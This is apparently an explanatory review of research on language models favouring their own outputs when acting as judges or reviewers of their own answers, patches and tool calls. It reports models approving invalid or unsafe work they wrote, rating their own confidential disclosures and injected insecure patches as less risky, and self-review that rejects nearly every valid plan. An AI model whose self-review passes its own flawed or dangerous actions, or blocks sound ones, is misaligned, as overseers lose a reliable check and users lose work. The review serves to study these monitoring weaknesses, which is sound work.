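The researchers applied this to the tasks from both 2025 studies, to Panickssery and colleagues' news summaries, and to the QuALITY reading-comprehension questions that Mahbub and Feng used. The table shows some results. The substitute column is the judge's figure for its own answers minus the excess.

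| Judge | Task | Probability given to its own inferior answer | Probability given to a substitute (implied) | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QuALITY | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
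| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |

When Qwen2.5-7B had written the worse of two replies, it gave its own reply an average probability of 37.6% of being the better one. It gave other models' worse replies 32.7%, so most of its apparent self-preference was a failure to spot the better reply. The remaining 4.9 percentage points depended on the reply being its own, and this difference was statistically significant across 2,261 comparisons.

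Gemma-2-9B was fairly good at rejecting other models' inferior replies, but it gave its own inferior replies more than twice the probability it gave theirs. Llama-3.1-8B judged its own wrong answers more harshly than other models'. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points but shows no excess self-preference against the same rival after controls, which matches the coin-tossing example.

Some large models still showed substantial excess self-preference after controls. Qwen2.5-72B's excess was 20.0 points on mathematics, 19.3 on MMLU and 10.3 on programming. Llama-3.3-70B's was 23.3 points on MMLU but −3.8 on mathematics, so a model's self-preference on one task does not reliably predict its self-preference on another.

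The paper's abstract says that 51% of "examples" remain statistically significant. Each example is one judge's result on one dataset, and 28 of the 54 in the main table have p below 0.05. The introduction attributes 89.6% of self-preference, on average, to evaluator uncertainty, and the conclusion likewise says that only 10.4% exceeds the baseline. The abstract instead says that the significant examples cover 89.6% of total self-preference, which sounds as if most of it remained after controls.

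The table supports the introduction. If you leave out the four results on news summaries, the average percentage reduction across the remaining 50 is about 89.6%. But this average lets negative results offset positive ones. Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU counts as a reduction of 167%, for example, because its excess was below zero. Among the 28 significant results, the excess ranges from 1.0 to 23.3 points and averages about 10. That average is probably somewhat too high, since picking out significant results favours large estimates. It still gives a better idea of what to expect from a model that does favour itself. (The text and the table disagree in places. For Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, the text describes a fall from 49% to 3.2%, while the table has 39.1% and 6.8.)

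A model may still favor its own output even if the measured preference loses statistical significance after controls. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, had an excess of 9.4 points on MATH500 with p = 0.051, from only 29 examples.

The part that the baseline subtracts is also harmful. If a reviewer approves a deletion because it cannot tell which branches are in use, colleagues lose their work just as they would if the reviewer had favoured its own plan.

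### Whether the substitutes are a fair comparison

Two answers can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. One may contain a small slip at the end of a sound argument, while the other is nonsense. The measured excess will be too large if the judge's own wrong answers are more plausible than the substitutes, and too small if they are less plausible.

The results on news summaries show how this can go wrong. GPT-4 had an excess of −22.8 points on the XSUM articles, which taken literally would mean a strong bias against its own summaries. But the substitutes for its summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, which are all newer than GPT-4, so they may simply have lost to the rival's summaries by less than GPT-4's did.

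The researchers report a correlation of 0.85 between how often a judge's answers were better and how often its substitutes' answers were better to support their matching. This shows that the groups are similar in overall ability, but not that the paired answers are equally plausible. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own developer made little difference.

They also tried two stricter ways of choosing substitutes on the checkable tasks. One kept only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge's, so only the explanation changed. If shared errors account for the excess, it should disappear in this test.

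For Qwen2.5-32B, the excess was 11.6 points with the full set and 11.8 with these substitutes. For Llama-3.3-70B, it rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Believing the answer therefore doesn't seem to explain the excess in these two models, although they may have found their own explanations more familiar or convincing. For Qwen2.5-7B, the excess fell from about 0.5 points to −5.4.

The other method kept only the two substitutes closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B's excess then fell to 3.9 points and Llama-3.3-70B's to 2.1, with standard errors of more than 3 points. The paper reports that the excess changed sign between methods for two judges, but its table shows this for four of the eleven. These changes mostly involve small effects. Still, the baseline is better at showing that raw self-preference rates are inflated than at giving an exact figure for any one model.

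Another limit of the method is that the substitutes also come from language models. A judge that favors language-model writing in general will favor the substitutes too, so the subtraction will remove the effects of both that preference and the judge's lack of skill.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In their main experiments, Chen, Wei and colleagues required an immediate one-letter verdict. When they let the judges reason step by step first, the harmful rate fell, from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 and from 34.3% to 21.2% for Llama-3.3-70B.

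This could mean that reasoning reduces favouritism or just that it makes judges more accurate. The baseline should distinguish these explanations, but the results in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* are mixed. The excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and task, but on MATH500 it rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B. The number of examples also differs greatly (29 without reasoning and 148 with it for Qwen2.5-7B), so the changes may partly come from different questions. Reasoning probably makes these judges more accurate on mathematics, but there is little reason to rely on it to remove self-preference.

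### A taste for model-written text in general

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one by a person and one by a model. The models chose the model-written product descriptions far more often than people did. The same five models wrote the descriptions and made the choices, so the data can also show whether each model favored its own descriptions more than other models'.

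Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices. For each combination of writer and chooser, he modelled the share of choices that went to the model-written text as

share = average + writer effect + chooser effect + γ (if writer and chooser are the same model) + error.

The writer effect measures how appealing a model's text is to all choosers, and the chooser effect measures how strongly a model favors model-written text in general. γ measures the own-model premium, which is the preference for a model's own text that remains after accounting for both effects.

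For products, models chose their own descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions over the human ones 77.5% of the time, a self-preference premium of 1.3 percentage points. The premium was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. The pooled estimate was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test the pooled estimate, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as each writer's "own" model in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these assignments gave a premium at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.14.

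The models' shared preference was much stronger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. A reviewer from another developer might well have this shared preference, even though it wouldn't share a model's preference for its own text. The gold labels in *Beyond the Surface* could reflect the same bias, since language models supplied them.

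Żatuchin estimates that his pooled test had a 97% chance of detecting an own-model premium of 5 points and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4 points. A large premium is therefore unlikely in this setting, but one of 2 or 3 points remains possible.

A more conventional regression on the individual choices would have shown a highly significant premium. Żatuchin rejects that result because it treats the choices as independent, but results for whole combinations of writer and chooser varied about four times as much as they would if the choices were independent. In three runs of one combination, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. Żatuchin also discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and that the question bears on its business. The counts are public, so others can check his calculations.

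He applied the same method to a question-answering experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which four models could rely on either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. The own-model premium was 14.8 points (p = 0.042). But a passage a model writes to answer a question contains the answer that model would already give, so the premium could reflect agreement with the content. This is less of a concern when two descriptions of a product use the same facts.

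### Scoring one text at a time

Not all the quality-controlled evidence suggests a small effect. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) studied twelve models that can process images. Each model captioned 4,500 images, then scored every model's captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores. As in most self-review, the models judged one text at a time.

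The researchers put the average scores in a grid, with one row for each caption writer and one column for each judge. They first rescaled every column to have the same mean and spread, so that a generous judge would not look biased. Then they rescaled every row, so that a model that writes good captions would not look favoured. After both steps, all twelve models still gave their own captions higher scores than average, with and without reference captions. Some related models, such as those in the LLaVA family, also tended to favour one another's captions.

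The consistency across twelve models is good evidence that some self-preference remains after controlling for quality. It doesn't show much about how large that preference is, because the rescaling divides out the spread of the scores. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest value, 3.02 standard deviations, which is close to the maximum possible with twelve models. A value that high means the other judges largely agreed about InternVL's captions and InternVL's own score stood apart from theirs, but the gap in the original scores could still be small.

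Shared error is also possible here. In one of the researchers' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unusually high score to its own caption, which described something that wasn't in the image. A model that misread an image when writing a caption may misread it again when scoring that caption, and adjusting for average quality doesn't correct for that.

These results are compatible with Żatuchin's if the own-model effect is widespread but usually modest. The effect also varies by model. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

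### Older models, and texts instead of actions

Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, including the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newest, such as Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from 2025. Since the excess differs so much between models of the same generation, the figures are weak evidence of how a newer model will behave.

The studies also don't measure approval. In all but the captioning study, the judge chose between two texts, and in the tests of undeserved preference one text was known or presumed to be better. An agent reviewing its own tool call normally sees only one proposal. This may weaken self-preference, as Pombal and colleagues' results suggest, but it also means the agent has no better alternative that could reveal a mistake. An excess of 5 or 20 points in these experiments therefore can't be converted into a false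 approval rate. Asking a model whether to accept an edit to its own draft is somewhat closer to approving an action, but the model is still judging text. Chen, Wang and colleagues list agent tasks among those that still need testing.

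## The same action judged as the model's own or as someone else's

An agent may judge a tool call too leniently because it proposed the call itself, even when it has no rival proposal to compare. In March 2026, Khullar and colleagues tested for this by placing the same action at different points in the conversation. Most of their actions were code patches or steps on a computer, which are closer to tool calls than summaries and chat answers are.

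### Where the action appears

In a conversation with a language model, the user's turns contain what the model receives and the assistant's turns contain what it writes. The researchers asked models to rate actions in three formats:

- **Baseline:** a user turn in a new conversation contains the action and asks for a rating.
- **Previous turn:** the action is in the assistant's previous turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
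- **Same turn:** the user asks for an action and a rating together, and the model writes both in one response.

In the previous-turn and same-turn formats, attribution is implicit, because only the layout of the conversation suggests that the model wrote the action. Explicit attribution means telling the model who wrote the action, as in "you wrote this". Researchers can also test the previous-turn format with somebody else's action by prefilling, which means inserting text that the model didn't write into an assistant turn.

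Because the action is the same in every format, neither its quality nor its style can explain a difference in ratings. A model that misses the same bugs in all three formats shows no self-attribution bias, because the shared errors cancel out.

The main experiments covered four kinds of action.

| Setting | Actions under review | What the model judged |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Patches that the models wrote for real software issues | Correctness, from 0 to 10 |
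| Code risk | Patches with a security flaw, which the models wrote after reading a planted instruction | Risk, from 0 to 10, or whether to approve |
| Computer use | 200 prepared scenarios, half with phishing or scam emails | Risk, from 0 to 10 |
| Office email | Disclosures of confidential documents in a simulated company | Risk, from 0 to 10 |

The software issues came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects, with tests that show whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. For the risk setting, they added code comments that seemed to come from the project's maintainers and asked for something unsafe, such as running shell commands insecurely. They kept only the patches in which the model complied.

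The paper gives the number of models as ten but names eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5, two open-weight GPT-OSS models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. All date from 2025 or earlier. Self-attribution bias appeared in every model, but not in every combination of model and setting.

### Effects on ratings and approval

In the code-correctness setting, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means the model rated a failing patch above a passing one about 1% of the time at baseline and 11% in the same turn. The baseline is very high for a model that reads a patch without running it, so these patches may have been unusually easy to judge.

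AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones. If every rating had risen by two points, the order would have stayed the same, and a developer could have raised the approval threshold by two points to compensate. Suppose instead that a failing patch goes from 4 to 7 while a passing one goes from 8 to 8.5. A threshold of 6 now lets both through, and a threshold high enough to reject the failing patch will also reject some passing patches that used to be approved.

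The paper is inconsistent about which model the values 0.99, 0.92 and 0.89 belong to. According to the figure's caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as the off-policy comparison. According to the text, which cites the same figure, Claude Sonnet 4 was the reviewer in both cases. The caption is more specific, so the values are probably GPT-5's.

The fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 doesn't depend on whether the caption is right, because both figures come from one model rating its own patches in different formats. Off-policy AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both self-attributed formats, which is why Khullar and colleagues warn against relying on tests with stored examples. But if the caption is right, the off-policy condition also had a different reviewer, and some of the gap between the conditions could be a difference between GPT-5 and Claude.

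The clearest result about approval comes from the planted comments, where self-attribution in one setting made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the unsafe instruction. All of these patches were unsafe, so the false approval rate rose fivefold. We can't work out from the ratio alone what share of the unsafe patches the model approved, since a rise from 2% to 10% and one from 15% to 75% are both fivefold. Because the set contained no sound patches, we also can't know whether the model became worse at telling good patches from bad ones or approved more of everything.

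In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk at baseline, but 0 when the disclosure appeared to be its own. Such reversals were uncommon, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. An average shift of about one point can therefore hide a few cases in which the model's risk rating drops from near the maximum to 0.

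### Judging an action that has already happened

An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reported that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after researchers forced them to click it than when they judged the click in isolation. This is a good example of the effect, but not of pre-action review, because the model had apparently already clicked the link.

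The computer-use experiments in the later paper have the same problem. At baseline, the model judges an action that someone might take, while in the other formats it judges an action that it seems to have taken. This changes both the apparent author and the timing, and timing alone could affect the rating. For example, a model might lower its rating because the conversation shows no harm after the click, or because it can no longer prevent the click.

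The coding experiments are closer to approval before execution, since a patch does nothing until someone merges it. The same bias is reasonable to expect when an agent reviews a command it has proposed but not run, but this is an inference from these results, since Khullar and colleagues didn't test it directly in the computer-use settings.

They also left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, or replaced the action with a safer one. That makes sense, since comparing ratings requires a rating in both formats. But an agent that disowns a dangerous action or proposes a safer one has done what a reviewer should do, so leaving these cases out probably makes the models look more lenient than they would be in practice.

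The tasks were also short. A real agent might review a command after fifty earlier steps, some of which the software has shortened to save space. Khullar and colleagues did not study conversations this long, so we don't know whether the bias grows as an agent carries out more of its plan or fades as the conversation fills with tool results.

### The author matters as well as the position

Models might simply be stricter about anything a user sends them. If so, a patch would get a higher rating in the assistant's turn whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers had models rate one another's patches in the same formats. The comparison is

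extra shift for own text = Δ(own patch) − Δ(another model's patch),

where Δ is again the change in rating when the patch is presented as the model's own. Suppose a model rates its own patch 5 at baseline and 7 in the assistant's turn, and rates another model's patch 5 and 5.5. Then Δ is 2 for its own patch and 0.5 for the other, so the extra shift is 1.5 points. If models were just harsher towards users, the extra shift would be zero.

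For code, the bias was strongest when the reviewer had written the patch, and it often disappeared when another model had written it. Most of the bias therefore can't be explained by models judging user turns more harshly in general. A model may not treat a prefilled patch as its own if it notices that the patch is unlike anything it would write. In that case, recognition or familiarity would still play a part, even though style can't explain why the same patch gets two different ratings.

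However, the pattern did not hold everywhere. Ratings still shifted noticeably in the 200 computer-use scenarios, although these contained no actions by the models under test. The results for essays on ethical questions, which were also off-policy, are harder to interpret. According to the text, models more often rated an essay as less harmful when it appeared to be their own. But in the paper's ranking of ten models by average shift, only three moved in that direction, led by Claude 3.5 Haiku with 0.74 points. The other seven became more critical, with Gemma 3 moving by 2.42 points, so self-attribution can make a model harsher, at least towards text it didn't write.

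### Telling the model who wrote it

In the same study, explicit authorship labels had little effect. The researchers presented insecure patches in the baseline format and varied only the stated author. Each model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the reviewer, to another model or to nobody. Moving the patch into the assistant's turn lowered the ratings much more.

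Chae and colleagues, whose judges showed no overall preference for their own unlabelled selections of story ingredients, found a clear effect from labels alone. In a second experiment, the researchers gave each of the ten judges 40 pairs of selections, one its own and one another model's, that it had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored every selection twice, once with the label "your own selection" and once with a label that attributed it to "another language model", and repeated each rating three times. Half of the labels were therefore false. The researchers fitted the model

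score = β₀ + β₁ × (label says own) + β₂ × (really its own) + β₃ × (both) + judge and selection effects + error,

in which each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale (β₁). The true source made a difference of 0.02 points (β₂), and the combination −0.01 (β₃), neither of which was statistically significant. A judge thus responded to a false label just as it did to a true one.

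All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the other. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but less under the "own" label. The unlabelled scores are useful because a developer who compares only the labelled ones can't tell whether a judge overrates its own selections or underrates other models'.

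These results conflict less with those of Khullar and colleagues than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. The code ratings could therefore include a label effect nearly as large as the one for story ingredients, but too small to stand out beside the effect of moving the patch. The quality of story ingredients is also a matter of taste, so a label can influence their score more than it can influence the score of a patch with a visible security flaw.

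When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the effect was smaller and didn't always favour work labelled as the judge's own. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, along with the scores for novelty and excitement. But it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12 points, and the change in expected effectiveness was not significant. Feasibility and effectiveness are the criteria closest to what an action reviewer has to judge, which is whether the action will work. On that evidence, a label wouldn't do much to make an agent approve its own plans.

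Labels can have a bigger effect when they are attached to an argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When a model chose the right option, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong one and asked again. They had instructed the same model to write that argument in a separate session. In one condition they didn't mention where the argument came from, and in the other they truthfully told the model that it had produced the reasoning earlier.

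Without the label, the models abandoned the correct answer 48.7% of the time on average. With it, they did so 55.7% of the time. The rate rose for every model, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Abandoned the correct answer, no label | Abandoned it, argument labelled as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |
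| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |

The researchers had turned off extended reasoning, so the figures may differ for models that reason before answering. The result also doesn't fit well with the simple account that models defend whatever they said first, because the correct answer was already in the conversation as the model's own, and the label led the model away from it. For an agent that reviews its own calls, this suggests that it is risky to present the agent's reasons as the reviewer's earlier thinking, since that label can make a bad argument more persuasive.

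Other experiments used the names of real models as labels, which makes the results harder to interpret. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's blog posts. Claude's posts scored 60% with the correct label and about 18% when labeled as Gemini's. A model's name also brings its reputation to mind, so the drop doesn't necessarily show that judges treat their own work differently from others' work. Panickssery and colleagues also named the sources in their label swap, which reversed the self-preference of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on XSUM.

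Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, varied what GPT-4o was told about its identity. Through OpenAI's API, the model didn't reliably identify itself by name. When asked to pair "GPT" and "Claude" with positive and negative words, it favoured GPT in 51% of its pairings, no better than chance. Adding a line that told it that it was ChatGPT raised this to 91%, while telling it instead that it was Claude lowered it to 0.4%.

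The effect was much smaller when the models rated something practical. When GPT-4o was assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it rated a proposed security product 5.74 out of 7 if the product ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini. When it was assigned the identity of Gemini, it rated the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons, which covered job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. Asking the models to be neutral made little difference.

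These experiments are about names and affiliations, which shell commands don't usually include. They could matter in a system where several agents sign their proposals. When a single agent checks its own call, the layout of the conversation is the more important cue. A developer who only deletes "you wrote this" from the review prompt leaves the stronger cue in place, which is the proposal's position in the assistant's turn.

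### Errors a model corrects only in a user's message

In the work on ratings, researchers ask a model to judge something. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model will notice an error when nobody has asked it to check. Tsui placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued. A model might correct a user who claims that 1 + 1 = 3, but end its turn without comment if the same claim is in its own answer.

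The errors came from three sets of problems. One had 286 trivial questions with simple wrong answers. Another had 1,313 school mathematics problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 had inserted into the working, and the last had 448 problems with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message),

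where accuracy is the share of problems on which the model still reaches the right final answer. If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. The division is there to separate failing to use a skill from not having it, since a model that corrects an error in one position clearly has the knowledge to do so.

Across 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B on the school mathematics problems it was 97.1%, so the model hardly ever corrected an error in its own answer that it could correct in a user's. Two closed models also had large blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

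Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With Qwen3-32B in its non-reasoning mode, average accuracy across the three sets rose from 4.5% to 79.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common sets of training conversations, the median example contained no words like "wait" or "hold on" that signal a correction. In two large sets produced by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. When he fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of these examples weren't mathematical, so the model had probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics.

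He also looked for the effect of position in the activations of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He calculated the average difference between their activations when an error was in the assistant's turn and when it was in the user's, then subtracted that difference while the models processed an error of their own. The models corrected more of their errors, including on problem sets he hadn't used to calculate the difference. Adding "Wait" barely changed the activations along this direction, so it seems to prompt corrections in some way other than making the model treat its answer as the user's.

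The 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often an agent will miss its own mistakes in a review, because the model was in the middle of an answer and nobody had asked it to check for errors. A pre-action review asks for a verdict, which already prompts the model to look again and may have some of the same effect as "Wait" does here. Most of the errors also came from elsewhere, which makes this an off-policy test. Khullar and colleagues found little bias for off-policy code when they asked for a rating, so the large gap here is probably due more to the missing request than to leniency.

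The effect was smaller for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui showed a model its own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message, the model caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the model knew enough to correct. The result also suggests that changing where an action appears won't help a reviewer catch most bad proposals, because it may be unable to see what is wrong with them in any position.

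Every problem used to test "Wait" as a remedy contained an error, so reconsidering could only help. The experiment therefore couldn't measure how often the word would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, which for an agent would mean blocking a sound tool call.

### Longer reasoning

The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for hidden reasoning before it rated the risk of a patch. Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce self-attribution bias. Where it did, the researchers think the reason may be that the conversation then looked less like the one in which the model wrote the patch. Tsui, however, found that models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. On two of the three problem sets, a version of Llama 70B trained on reasoning examples was slightly better at recovering from errors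 in its own answer than in a user's.

These findings are compatible, because one study measured whether a model starts checking and the other measured how leniently it judges when told to. Reasoning models have learned to stop and reconsider, which is enough to find a wrong sum. Once a model is judging a patch, more time may give it more room to justify a favourable view. That explanation is speculative, and the evidence on reasoning length comes from one 2025 model in one setting. Still, developers shouldn't assume that a larger reasoning budget will remove the bias.

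### Accepting a correction to one's own draft

If models are attached to their own work, they might resist corrections to it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a given word. Four models wrote drafts, and the researchers kept those that broke an instruction. For each one, they found a small edit that fixed the fault without breaking anything else, according to the checking program. The model that had written the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A different model made the same decision in a new conversation. Neither model knew that a program had verified the edit.

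Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to 2.7), so the writers showed no sign of defending their own drafts. An earlier, smaller test with 27 drafts and two models had found identical acceptance rates of 84.0%.

But the comparison has a problem, which is visible in the results for each author.

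| Author | Drafts | Edits rejected by the author | Edits rejected by fresh models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |

Models reviewing edits to their own drafts all rejected close to 15%, while the fresh models rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. Because the fresh reviewer was always a different model, the gap depends on how strict that model was. Llama seems very open to correction of its own drafts mainly because the models it was compared with rejected so many edits. A fairer test would also show each draft to the model that wrote it in a new conversation, as Khullar and colleagues did with patches. Guey and Bougault suggest having every other model judge each draft, which would at least average out the differences in strictness.

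The researchers don't rule out self-preference effects smaller than about 13 points. Taken at face value, the interval allows at most 2.7 points, but that limit is too tight given the comparator problem. The researchers deliberately used mid-tier models because stronger ones break too few of these instructions. When author models rejected an edit, 38 of their 39 stated reasons were about a supposed flaw in it, and one was a preference for the original. GPT-4o mini sorted the reasons, and a model's stated reason isn't necessarily what produced its decision.

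Even a well-controlled null result here would not rule out self-attribution bias in action review. The edit shows the model where the fault is and how to fix it, so the model only has to recognise an improvement. An agent reviewing its own deletion command has to work out without such a hint that the branches are on a shared server. The main test also used only good edits, so a model that accepted every user suggestion would have had a perfect score.

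## How often self-review accepts the first plan, answer or tool call

To estimate how many bad proposals a reviewer will approve, a developer needs its verdicts on proposals that have been independently marked as good or bad, not just a shift in its ratings. Researchers have mostly collected such verdicts for puzzles and mathematics, where a program can check a plan or an answer. Tool calls are harder to mark because whether a call is good depends on what the user wanted and what else is on the server.

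Approval rates range from zero to more than 90%, and GPT-4 came close to both extremes on two versions of the same puzzle. An average across plans, answers and tool calls would therefore mean very little.

### Plans that GPT-4 wrote and reviewed

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, an old planning puzzle in which a hand moves blocks on a table, one at a time, to turn the starting stacks into the required ones. GPT-4 wrote a plan, which is a list of moves. It then received the rules, the puzzle and the plan in a separate prompt and judged whether the plan was valid. If GPT-4 rejected the plan, its reasons were added to the prompt for the next attempt. The loop stopped when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 attempts.

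The researchers ran this loop on 100 puzzles and checked the final plan for each with VAL, a program that follows a plan move by move.

| Last plan in the loop | GPT-4 approved | GPT-4 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Invalid | 38 | 7 | 45 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

GPT-4 approved 92 of the 100 plans, including 38 of the 45 invalid ones, a false approval rate of 84%. It rejected 1 of the 55 valid plans, a false rejection rate of 2%. Discrimination was 54/55 − 38/45 = 0.14, so GPT-4 was only slightly more likely to approve a valid plan than an invalid one. Of the plans it approved, 41% would have failed.

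The loop produced 55 valid plans, compared with 40 from GPT-4's first attempts. But Valmeekam and colleagues point out that this could be because GPT-4 had several attempts at each puzzle, regardless of how good its reviews were. When VAL reviewed the plans instead of GPT-4, the loop solved 88 of the 100 puzzles.

### Why 92% isn't the approval rate for first plans

The loop ends as soon as GPT-4 approves a plan, so the last plan is nearly always an approved one, even if the reviewer is strict. A reviewer that approved one plan in five at random would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of approving at least one of 15 plans. Its approval rate for last plans would be higher than GPT-4's.

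The approval rate per plan, about 26%, better shows how strict GPT-4 was. The loop averaged 3.48 attempts per puzzle, or about 348 plans in all, and GPT-4 approved 92 of them.

The false approval rate per plan must also be lower than 84%, unless every plan that GPT-4 rejected along the way was valid. If all the rejected plans were invalid, there were about 293 invalid plans in total, and GPT-4 approved 38 of them, or 13%. The true rate is therefore between 13% and 84%. The 84% is still the right figure for the invalid plans left at the end of such a loop, but it doesn't measure how GPT-4 would judge the first plan it was shown.

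### One verdict per plan

In a follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 for one verdict on each of 100 Blocksworld plans it had written. It accepted 53 of the 55 valid plans and 17 of the 45 invalid ones, for an overall approval rate of 70% and a false approval rate of 38%.

The earlier experiment also had 55 valid and 45 invalid plans, so both may have used the same plans. If so, the difference between 84% and 38% would have to come from the prompts. The newer prompt required a verdict and an explanation in a fixed format, while the older one set no format for GPT-4's feedback.

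The researchers repeated the test with Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic as Blocksworld but misleading names. For example, one action is called "succumb" and requires a condition called "pain". GPT-4 had written 3 valid plans and 97 invalid ones, and it rejected all 100. Its false approval rate was zero, but it would have stopped the agent from carrying out any of the plans, including the valid ones.

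The researchers also gave GPT-4 two other kinds of puzzle. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player assigns colours to points so that no two connected points have the same colour. The researchers constructed most of the solutions under review, some correct and some with deliberate errors, and GPT-4 wrote the other 100 for each kind of puzzle. The last two columns of the table show how many of 100 puzzles GPT-4 solved at the first attempt, and how many it solved when it reviewed its own solutions for up to 15 rounds.

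| Puzzle | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Solved at first attempt | Solved with self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% |

When GPT-4 reviewed its own graph colourings, it usually rejected the correct ones, replaced them with wrong ones and ran out of rounds. Self-review made the results worse because it was too strict, not because it approved everything. But it distinguished correct colourings from wrong ones almost as poorly as automatic approval would, accepting 4.2% of the correct ones and 6.5% of the wrong ones.

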